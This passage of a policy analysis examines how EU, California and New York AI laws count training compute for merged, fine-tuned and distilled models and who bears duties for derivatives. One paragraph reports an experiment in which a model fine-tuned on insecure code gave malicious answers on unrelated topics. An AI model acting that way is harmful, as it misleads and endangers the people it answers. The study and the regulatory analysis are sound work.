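Suppose a company averages the weights of two models from different developers, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the European Commission's annex, the merged model's total includes the training compute of both, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes systemic risk. Averaging two models of 100 billion parameters each takes only about 2 × 10^11 operations, far below the one-third threshold of 2 × 10^24.

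The company therefore isn't a provider on the ordinary reading of the one-third rule. The original developers have no reason to notify the Commission either, since their models are still at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. So nobody has to report the merged model, even though the law presumes that it has systemic risk.

Fine-tuning can create the same gap, but only if the original model was trained with more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Merging has no such minimum, since eleven unrelated models of 10^24 FLOP each would together pass the threshold.

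The Commission could close the gap by treating one parent as the original model and the other parent's training as part of the modification. The modification would then count as 6 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the one-third threshold. The annex partly supports this, because it attributes the compute behind merged weights to the new model. But the rule for modifiers concerns compute "used for the modification", and it is hard to argue that a company used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to average two sets of weights. Under this reading, almost anyone who merges two general-purpose models of similar size and releases the result in the EU would also become a provider, including small firms that did no training.

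How much the gap matters depends on how merging affects a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues point out that abilities don't grow in proportion to the combined compute, so adding the full totals overstates what the merged model can do. They also warn that a rule requiring this could discourage a useful technique, since some leading developers routinely train parallel branches of a model and merge them. A merged model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is probably weaker than a model trained from scratch with that much compute, and its provider could contest the presumption of systemic risk on that basis. That makes the missing notification less alarming, but it also weakens the case for adding the totals.

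There is no gap if one company developed both parent models. That company is the provider whether the merged model is new or a continuation of an old one, and the Commission expects providers to keep tracking their compute totals after release.

The annex treats reused weights like merged ones. Even brief fine-tuning of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP produces a derivative whose total is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. An inclusive count therefore puts a very large number of derivatives over the threshold. The only reason their makers usually have no duties is that they don't become providers under the one-third rule.

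### Parents that share a base model

The two parents in a merger may be fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Suppose the base took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each version added 5 × 10^23. Adding the parents' totals counts the base twice and gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while counting it once gives 6 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

The annex includes "the training compute used to train the combined model weights" but has no rule for compute that the combined models share. Counting a shared base once is the more natural reading, because that training happened only once. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend this approach, adding the compute unique to each version to that single count.

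Checkpoint averaging shows why training shared by merged models should be counted only once. Developers often save copies of a model during training and average the last few, which tends to improve the result. If a developer averaged ten copies from the end of a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and counted each copy's whole history, the total would be nearly 3 × 10^25, and the model would pass the systemic-risk threshold because of a step that took almost no compute. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the total stays at 3 × 10^24.

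To count a shared base model's compute only once, a company has to know that the models it merged share a base. A company that downloaded both models may not know this, and if it assumes they are unrelated, it will count the base twice and overstate the total.

### A distilled student

Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token it produces. Another company pays for access and has the teacher write 100 billion tokens of text, which the company keeps private. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since no weights change:

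2 × (200 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^22 FLOP

The company then trains a student with 30 billion parameters, starting from scratch, on a trillion tokens that include the teacher's text:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Under the European Commission's annex, the student's cumulative total is about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2% of the systemic-risk threshold. If the teacher's training compute also counted, the total would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 200 times as much.

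The student is above 10^23 FLOP even on the narrower count, so it probably qualifies as a general-purpose model and the company is its provider. The one-third rule doesn't apply because nobody modified the teacher.

Using the teacher differently changes the total, but not by enough to reach 10^25. If the company keeps only one token in ten, the teacher has to generate a trillion tokens, and the total rises to 5.8 × 10^23. If the company publishes the teacher's text, the total falls to 1.8 × 10^23. The student's total would reach 10^25 only if the teacher generated about 25 trillion tokens.

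The company may also have trouble calculating the first number, because it needs to know how many parameters the teacher uses, and developers of closed models often keep that secret. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training dataset built from the answers of 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed compute. A developer who used a private dataset of this kind would have to guess much of the compute behind it.

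### When the teacher's provider makes the student

The result may be different if the same company develops both the teacher and the student. Because the European Commission counts a provider's later work as part of the same model's lifecycle, the student may legally be a version of the teacher. It would then share the teacher's systemic-risk status, regardless of its own total of 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) makes a similar point about the lower threshold, saying that smaller variants are still general-purpose models if the larger ones they came from were.

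A reasonable argument against this is that a lifecycle starts with a large pre-training run, and the student had its own, on a trillion tokens. The Commission describes such a run as foundational training on a large amount of data to build general capabilities. The annex also leaves out the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so a provider apparently needn't count it even when teacher and student are legally one model.

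The lifecycle view seems stronger when the provider made the student by cutting down the teacher's own weights and retraining them than when the student started from random weights. The Commission doesn't draw that distinction. If the lifecycle view is right, a developer that sells a small version of its flagship model must include that version in its systemic-risk assessment, while a competitor that makes an identical student from the flagship's outputs has only the ordinary duties.

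A developer might also keep the teacher to itself and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" teacher and consider it a possible loophole, depending on how well regulators check for unreleased models. The Act may already cover some of these teachers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. The Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Using a teacher to train the student that customers buy could well qualify.

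The student's developer must at least disclose the teacher. Providers have to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) breaks down field by field. In it, they must state which models generated any synthetic data, including both models on the market and their own unreleased ones. A regulator could therefore learn that a student came from a systemic-risk teacher, even though the teacher's training compute isn't counted in the student's total.

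### Whether the teacher's training should count

The argument for counting all the compute behind a model is that the threshold is supposed to indicate capability. If two models are equally capable, it is odd to examine one and ignore the other just because it was trained using another developer's model. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models because of the models they were distilled from.

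But adding the teacher's compute to the student's would give very different models nearly the same total. A hobbyist could use the same teacher's outputs to train a toy model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens. That training would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, but the toy model's total would be about 5 × 10^25, the same as the 30-billion-parameter student's. Nearly all of that total would be the teacher's compute, so it would not show how much either student had learned.

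Erben and colleagues also argue that, even with complete records, nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's training compute contributed to the quality of the data it generated, or how much that data improved the student. A popular teacher may have thousands of students, and all of its training compute would count toward each one.

These objections justify the Commission's exclusion as an accounting rule, but 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP is still not a good estimate of the student's abilities. Neither way of adding up the compute separates strong students from weak ones. To cover strong students reliably, the law needs either a test of their abilities or a rule based on the teacher's legal status.

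### Counting by default

Erben and colleagues offer the most developed alternative to the annex. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls it the most technically detailed defense of compute thresholds. Under its main rule, a technique counts if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that depend on the model's current state?

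AlphaGo Zero's games against itself count under the second question, because the positions are useful mainly for training that version of the program. Ordinary text from a teacher model doesn't count, because anyone could reuse it to train another model, just as they could reuse human-written text. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111, which explicitly mentions synthetic data generation. They also worry that a rule on synthetic data would treat companies that produce it themselves differently from those that buy it.

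Some forms of distillation do count. The teacher may supply "soft labels", which are its probabilities for every possible next token, instead of finished text. In the earlier example, the 200-billion-parameter teacher would have to process all trillion of the student's training tokens, which would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues count that computation but not the teacher's training. The Commission doesn't mention soft labels, though its general rule suggests the same result if the labels remain private.

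The two methods also differ on models with several experts, where each token passes through only some parts of the network. A developer can build one by joining existing models. The Commission's annex would add up the compute used to train all the weights, whereas Erben and colleagues would count only the total for the largest constituent model, because joining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and would reconsider it if that happened.

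| Model | Commission's annex | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merger of two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Merger of two versions of one base (5 × 10^24, plus 5 × 10^23 each) | 6 × 10^24, if the base counts once | 6 × 10^24 |
| Student trained on the teacher's private text | 2.2 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Student trained on soft labels for all its tokens | Probably 5.8 × 10^23 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
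| Four models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP joined as experts, before further training | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |

Erben and colleagues add two practical rules. First, developers would estimate their compute both from hardware records and from the model's design, and report the geometric mean. Among 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Second, developers could skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. Erben and colleagues consider an error of that size minor because the thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart.

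Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that later training should not count at all. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study, which counts it by default. Part of the reason is probably DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that reportedly used about 20 percent of its compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

They also want the EU to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. They want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and believe that 10^25 now includes too many older ones. They suggest, as one option, keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The Commission can change the figure without new primary legislation. With a higher threshold, fewer derivatives would exceed it through inherited compute. Neither the merger of two 6 × 10^24 models nor a lightly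 fine-tuned copy of a 5 × 10^25 model would reach 10^26. A distilled student would be further below the threshold than it is now.

### Adjusting for saved compute

In January 2025, six months before the Commission approved its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos instead asked how much compute a technique saves and then adjusted the threshold to compensate.

For fine-tuning, they were mainly concerned with the US executive order, which did not specify whether later training counted. They wanted it to count only when it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute, so that routine adjustments wouldn't burden anyone. The 15 percent comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The loss varies by about 1 percent for unrelated reasons, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for an improvement of 2 percent, which is large enough to be statistically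 distinguishable. The compute needed for that is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Cutting loss by 2 percent therefore takes about 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up to 15. By the same formula, adding one-third more compute, the Commission's threshold, cuts loss by about 4 percent.

The derivation is clear, but its result depends heavily on the exponent. With −0.10 instead of −0.15, the same improvement would take 22 percent more compute rather than roughly 15 percent. The scaling law also describes general training on broad data, whereas fine-tuning often targets a narrow skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. The 15 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate of the extra compute needed for a measurable general improvement, not of the amount that makes a model more dangerous.

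One of the paper's examples appears to be wrong. It says that, with a 15 percent rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15 percent to such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach the threshold with a 15 percent addition, the original model must already have used about 8.7 × 10^25. The paper's figure may come from taking 15 percent of 10^26, which gives the size of the addition, not of the original model. The mistake doesn't undermine the proposal, but it means the rule would reach fewer developers than the paper suggests.

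The proposal improves on the one-third rule by adding successive rounds of fine-tuning together, so a series of firms that each made a modest change could not stay below the threshold indefinitely. But President Trump revoked the executive order in the month the paper appeared. The European Commission went further than Pistillo and Villalobos asked by including all fine-tuning in the cumulative total, with no 15 percent minimum.

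Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and other ways of learning from an existing model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They suggested that a regulator could either cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The first rule would cover the student in the worked example, but the lower EU threshold would not, because the student's total is only 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission adopted neither proposal.

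The tenfold figure rests partly on students being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The teacher in the example has less than seven times as many parameters as its student but used more than 200 times as much compute, because the student's developer also trained it on much less data.

Pistillo and Villalobos's third technique, model expansion, adds new, untrained parameters to a small trained model. The developer then trains the larger model, which takes less compute than starting from scratch because part of it is already trained. They found reductions of 20 to 76 percent in published experiments, depending on the method. They proposed lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 for a cautious regulator. The first figure corresponds to a reduction of half and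 the second roughly to the maximum of 76 percent.

The Commission's guidelines count the training of reused weights toward the total, so a developer can't leave out the compute that went into the small model. But the guidelines make no adjustment for efficiency. If expanding a small model halves the compute needed, an expanded model with a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like a model trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, yet remain below the threshold.

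A special threshold for each technique would also be difficult to maintain, because the compute saved varies between methods and changes as researchers improve them. Better data or a better design can save compute too, and there is no clear reason for the law to adjust for expansion but not for those. Erben and colleagues prefer to handle efficiency through regular reviews of the general threshold, together with the Commission's power to designate capable models below it.

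The last proposal was to convert heavy inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer uses 10^15 instead, they treat the difference as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which brings the total to 10^26. They describe the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. They stress that the example is illustrative and that the conversion rate varies by task.

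The Commission did not adopt this proposal either. Ansari finds that no existing training-compute threshold mentions inference. The annex does count inference that produces private training data, so the same computation can raise a model's total when a developer trains on the answers but not when a customer only uses them. Erben and colleagues accept this distinction because the threshold applies to developers, while customers and other downstream firms decide how much inference to use.

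## The view that duties should extend to a model's descendants: SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

A law can cover a model's copies, modified versions and the models distilled from it because the original is covered, rather than by adding up the compute behind each one. The reasoning is that these derivatives inherit most of what made the original worth regulating, possibly without its safeguards. Maldonado (2026) argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that a distilled model may keep a frontier system's capabilities but lose its protections.

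California's SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act each extended duties to some of a model's descendants. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, dealt with modified copies but had no rule for distilled models. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, had no general category for modified copies but did include a distillation clause, which New York has since dropped.

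### Which derivatives SB 1047 covered

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's full duties. For a parent model trained with 10^26 operations, that compute threshold is 30 percent of the original compute, close to the European Commission's one third. Because the Californian threshold was a fixed amount, it would have been only 3 percent for a parent trained with 10^27 operations.

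Most other changes to a covered model produced a "covered model derivative".

| What someone makes from a covered model | Status under SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| An unmodified copy | Derivative |
| A copy changed after training by means other than fine-tuning | Derivative |
| A copy combined with other software | Derivative |
| A copy fine-tuned for more than $10 million, with up to 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative |
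| A copy fine-tuned for more than $10 million, with 3 × 10^25 operations or more | New covered model |
| A copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less | Neither, on the wording |
| A student trained from scratch on the model's outputs | Neither |

The gap for cheap fine-tuning is surprising, since nearly all fine-tuning is cheap. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25. The bill therefore covered fine-tuned models as derivatives only if the fine-tuning used between about 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, which is a narrow range. If compute prices had halved, the range would have almost disappeared.

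The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed in June didn't have this gap, because it counted any fine-tuned copy below 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. Legislators later added the $10 million condition, which made sense for new covered models because it kept smaller companies from becoming developers. But making a derivative carried no duties, so for derivatives the condition protected no small company and only narrowed what the original developer had to answer for. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes the compute threshold as the point where a fine-tune stops being a derivative, which suggests that smaller ones remain derivatives. Legislators may well have intended that, but the final text doesn't say it.

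The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data, and it counted the removal of safeguards as a post-training modification. Taken literally, this has an odd result: someone who removed a model's refusals by editing the weights directly would have made a derivative, but someone who used a thousand dollars of fine-tuning would not, unless the result became a derivative when combined with other software. Merging probably produced a derivative too, since averaging weights changes a model without new data.

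Fine-tuning also counted only if the starting model was already covered. Suppose a company takes a model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.5 × 10^26, well above the 10^26 threshold, but the fine-tuning rule doesn't apply because the parent wasn't covered. If the parent had been covered, the same 6 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The ordinary definition might still apply if "trained using" more than 10^26 operations includes another company's training, but the bill had no rule for adding the two companies' operations together.

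### What the original developer owed

The derivative category expanded the original developer's duties, and the phrase "controlled by the developer" limits only some of them.

A developer had to protect the derivatives it controlled against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. These duties did not apply to copies on other people's computers. The Assembly committee stressed this exemption to open-source developers, who had feared the bill would require a kill switch in every model they downloaded.

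The duties to assess and prevent harm had no such limit. Before training began, the developer needed a written protocol for testing whether derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The protocol had to describe how the tests dealt with later modifications. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to install safeguards that would keep the model and its derivatives from causing such harm, and to ensure that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause critical harm.

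A developer of open weights therefore had most of its responsibility for other people's copies of its model before release, while it could still decide not to publish. After release, it had to review its safeguards every year and submit a signed statement that assessed, among other things, the harm the model's derivatives might cause.

The bill didn't hold a developer responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm by a combined product if its model hadn't materially contributed to that harm. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the model's training-compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. But the bill voided contract terms that passed a developer's liability on to customers.

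Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* attributes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to concerns about innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how people used them. That objection is to compute thresholds in general and would apply even if the bill had no derivative category.

### New York's distillation clause

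The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had the same basic threshold as SB 1047. It also counted a model distilled from one that met this threshold as a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, had no minimum cost for distilled models.

"Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run at average US cloud prices, so failed experiments didn't count, and apparently neither did the fees for the teacher's outputs. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the $5 million minimum would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations. The 30-billion-parameter student used earlier to illustrate the EU rules would cost about $130,000 to train, a fortieth of the minimum.

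The Act's definition of distillation required a student model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher, but the Act gave no test for this, so it is unclear whether a student that matched its teacher at programming but not at biology would qualify. The clause also did not cover a student's student, because the teacher had to be a frontier model on the basis of its own compute and cost.

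Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the Act, said in *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". The Chinese company had attracted attention with a capable model reportedly trained for about $6 million. Bores acknowledged that the clause would not have covered that model, because he believed its teacher, OpenAI's o1, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He wanted the clause to cover a future model of the same kind.

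The first RAISE Act would often have failed to cover distilled models, because its duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Bores pointed out that a company could reach that total through about twenty distillations at $5 million each. But a newcomer with one excellent distilled model would have had no duties, even though DeepSeek had caused alarm as that kind of newcomer.

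The clause would mostly have applied to companies that were already large developers. Toner (2026) said in Senate testimony that the major AI companies routinely distill their own best models into cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. A model distilled this way could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and still count as a frontier model under the clause, so its developer would have had to test it and report incidents involving it.

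### A student that cost $6 million

Suppose a developer spends $140 million and 2 × 10^26 operations training a teacher model, which is then a covered model in California and a frontier model in New York. Someone then trains a smaller student model from scratch on the teacher's outputs. The final run costs $6 million and uses about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, and the student performs about as well as the teacher.

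| Who makes the student | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| A startup with no other frontier models | Not covered | Frontier model, but the startup has no duties |
| A company making its seventeenth such student | Not covered | Frontier model with full duties, since the company has now spent $102 million |
| The teacher's own developer | Not covered | Frontier model with full duties |

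SB 1047 did not cover the student, no matter who made it, because every kind of derivative in the bill was a copy of a covered model and the student's weights were not copied from the teacher. If the student helped someone cause a catastrophe, the attorney general might argue that the teacher had "materially enabled" the harm, but that case would be much harder to make than one about a modified copy.

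In New York, the startup would have had no duties, but its student would still have counted as a frontier model. A large developer's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, so the teacher's developer would have had to consider distillation by outsiders. This may have been the clause's most useful effect, although Bores didn't mention it when asked what deleting the clause would lose.

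### Whether developers can foresee what others will do

Both texts made a developer partly responsible for what other people did with its model, and industry groups objected strongly. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, argued that the companies deploying an open model control how people use it, not its original developer. It said a developer would have to predict the future to assess "an indefinite range of downstream uses". The group expected developers to stop releasing large open models in New York, leaving startups with worse or more expensive models. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, also objected that developers would be liable for uses they had no control over.

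Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores, described some evidence for this from an experiment to which he had made a small contribution. Researchers spent about $25 fine-tuning an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including a wish to have dinner with Hitler. The researchers had been studying a different question and did not expect this. Since they couldn't predict the effect of their own fine-tuning, a developer is unlikely to be able to predict the effects of fine-tuning done by others.

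But neither text required a developer to predict every use. SB 1047 required reasonable care. Under the RAISE Act, a developer was responsible for harm by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable changes to the design, security or safety protocols could have prevented or reduced the harm. The AI Alliance called these concepts untested. Bores replied that the law has long relied on what a reasonable person would do. Both are partly right, since courts often decide what was foreseeable but have rarely had to decide what a careful developer should expect from people who download its weights.

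Some modifications are easy to foresee, such as the cheap removal of an open model's safeguards. A developer can remove the safeguards from its own model before release and test what the model can then do. If the stripped model gives no real help with a biological weapon, a lightly modified copy probably won't either. If it does help, the developer learns of the risk without having to guess who will download the model.

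So developers could meet the duty, but it would still have discouraged some open releases. Bores described the Act as neutral between open and closed models, and found it strange that companies asked for rules based on risk but wanted to leave out the risk of publishing weights. Labenz answered that a neutral rule is still harder on open models, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw weights that others have downloaded. Bores said he didn't want to shut down open-source development, and that legislators could change the law if it had that effect. If a model could help cause mass casualties, the rule is meant to discourage its release. The stronger version of the industry's objection is that cautious lawyers would also hold back safe models.

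### Why New York removed the clause

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and industry groups began asking Governor Hochul to veto it. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul's draft crossed out the whole Act and replaced it with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers accepted her version. Bores negotiated a compromise that kept several of New York's provisions, but not the distillation clause.

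Neither Hochul nor the sponsors seem to have given a public reason for dropping that clause. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul criticized the Act for imposing broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The undefined phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" fits that criticism, but she was describing the whole Act. The AI Alliance came closer to criticizing the clause itself when it objected to obligations on companies "because they build AI derived from frontier models". Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* for the trade association NetChoice, complained of a patchwork of state laws and of liability misplaced on developers.

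As far as the public record shows, the sponsors had not turned against the clause. Bores had defended it in the interview as the only part of the Act that covered models like DeepSeek's. When Hochul signed the Act, Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes celebrated it as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

New York most likely dropped the clause because SB 53 had no counterpart to it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists its removal among the changes that aligned New York's definitions with California's. Bores knew how much companies value matching rules. He recalled winning the technology industry's support by exactly copying a California law on employees' inventions, so that compliance would take no extra work.

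Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) dates its entry into force to 19 March, so the distillation clause may have been law for eight days. The replacement text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, doesn't mention distillation, so the $6 million student is no longer a frontier model, even if the teacher's developer makes it.

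American lawmakers have since returned to distillation, but mainly to protect the owners of the models being distilled. The Institute for Law & AI reports that in April 2026 the White House warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies, and that a House committee unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In August, four senators from both parties introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the capabilities of American models.

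## The view that duties should fall on the largest developers: California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act

When New York dropped its distillation clause, it adopted California's approach, which assigns duties mainly by how much compute a company has used itself and how much revenue it has, rather than by where a model came from. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI rules largely agree on the core duties, such as publishing a safety plan and assessing risks, but differ on what to govern. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act place most of their duties on a few wealthy companies, and a company that modifies somebody else's model usually has no duties under either law.

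### The case for regulating companies

Rules that apply to each new model have to specify what counts as new, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any definition would work well. A strict definition would require a disclosure for every small change to a model or its scaffold, while a loose one could miss an important change that nobody had anticipated.

They suggest requiring large developers to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, a company would also disclose any decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. Its duties would be the same whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

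Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly, fail to vet employees who could sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Some risks come from a combination of models. They imagine a company that has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone, and a rule that assesses each model separately would miss those risks.

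Ball and Ramakrishnan think widely used AI systems are more like financial products than drugs, since they constantly face new attacks and need continuous monitoring. Regulators can approve individual drugs because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so the law regulates the bank itself.

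Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger of more than $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development. This would exclude startups and nearly everyone who adapts other people's models. Legislators could also track changes in company spending more easily than changes in training methods. A company might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already treat related companies as one for some purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such schemes to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

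The proposal is weakest for dangerous models behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the models this leaves out. Cheap derivatives of open models are one way such capabilities could spread.

### The definitions in SB 53

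The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), narrows its scope through four definitions:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
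- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power on it to meet the 10^26 specification.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developer |
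|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
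| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold therefore has several duties, but faces no civil penalty under the Act if it fails to publish or report. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

SB 53 only partly matches what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. They think a trigger that combines compute with company size is a sensible intermediate step, but they want the resulting duties to cover the company's activities as a whole. SB 53's framework and transparency reports apply only to the company's frontier models, but its whistleblower rules protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of the developer's foundation models, including small ones.

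### Whether another company's compute counts

Suppose a startup downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The definition of a frontier model includes the operations used in the original training run, without specifying who carried it out. The fine-tuned version's total is 2.01 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model.

But the startup is a frontier developer only if it trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used" enough computing power to meet the threshold. It has used 10^24 operations, 1 percent of the threshold, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53.

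The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, reads the definition this way and concludes that companies fine-tuning someone else's model have no obligations. A reader objected in a comment that the compute total includes the original training run, so a company that fine-tunes a model should have to count it. The text gives this objection some support, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original run.

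The startup's position is stronger, though. The definition already requires the person to have trained a frontier model. If other people's compute counted, the further condition on what "the person has used" would exclude nobody, and courts usually try to give every condition in a statute some effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) also describes a frontier developer as someone with access to enough compute to meet the threshold.

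The reader's interpretation would also have strange results. A hospital chain with $1 billion in revenue could become a large frontier developer, with the same duties as OpenAI, by spending a few thousand dollars to fine-tune an open frontier model. The legislature said it aimed to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and nothing suggests that it wanted to regulate hospitals for routine fine-tuning.

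But if only a company's own compute counts, a frontier model may have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 6 × 10^25. Under SB 53, the total of 1.5 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations on it, so neither has any duties. SB 1047 left it unclear whether such a model was covered.

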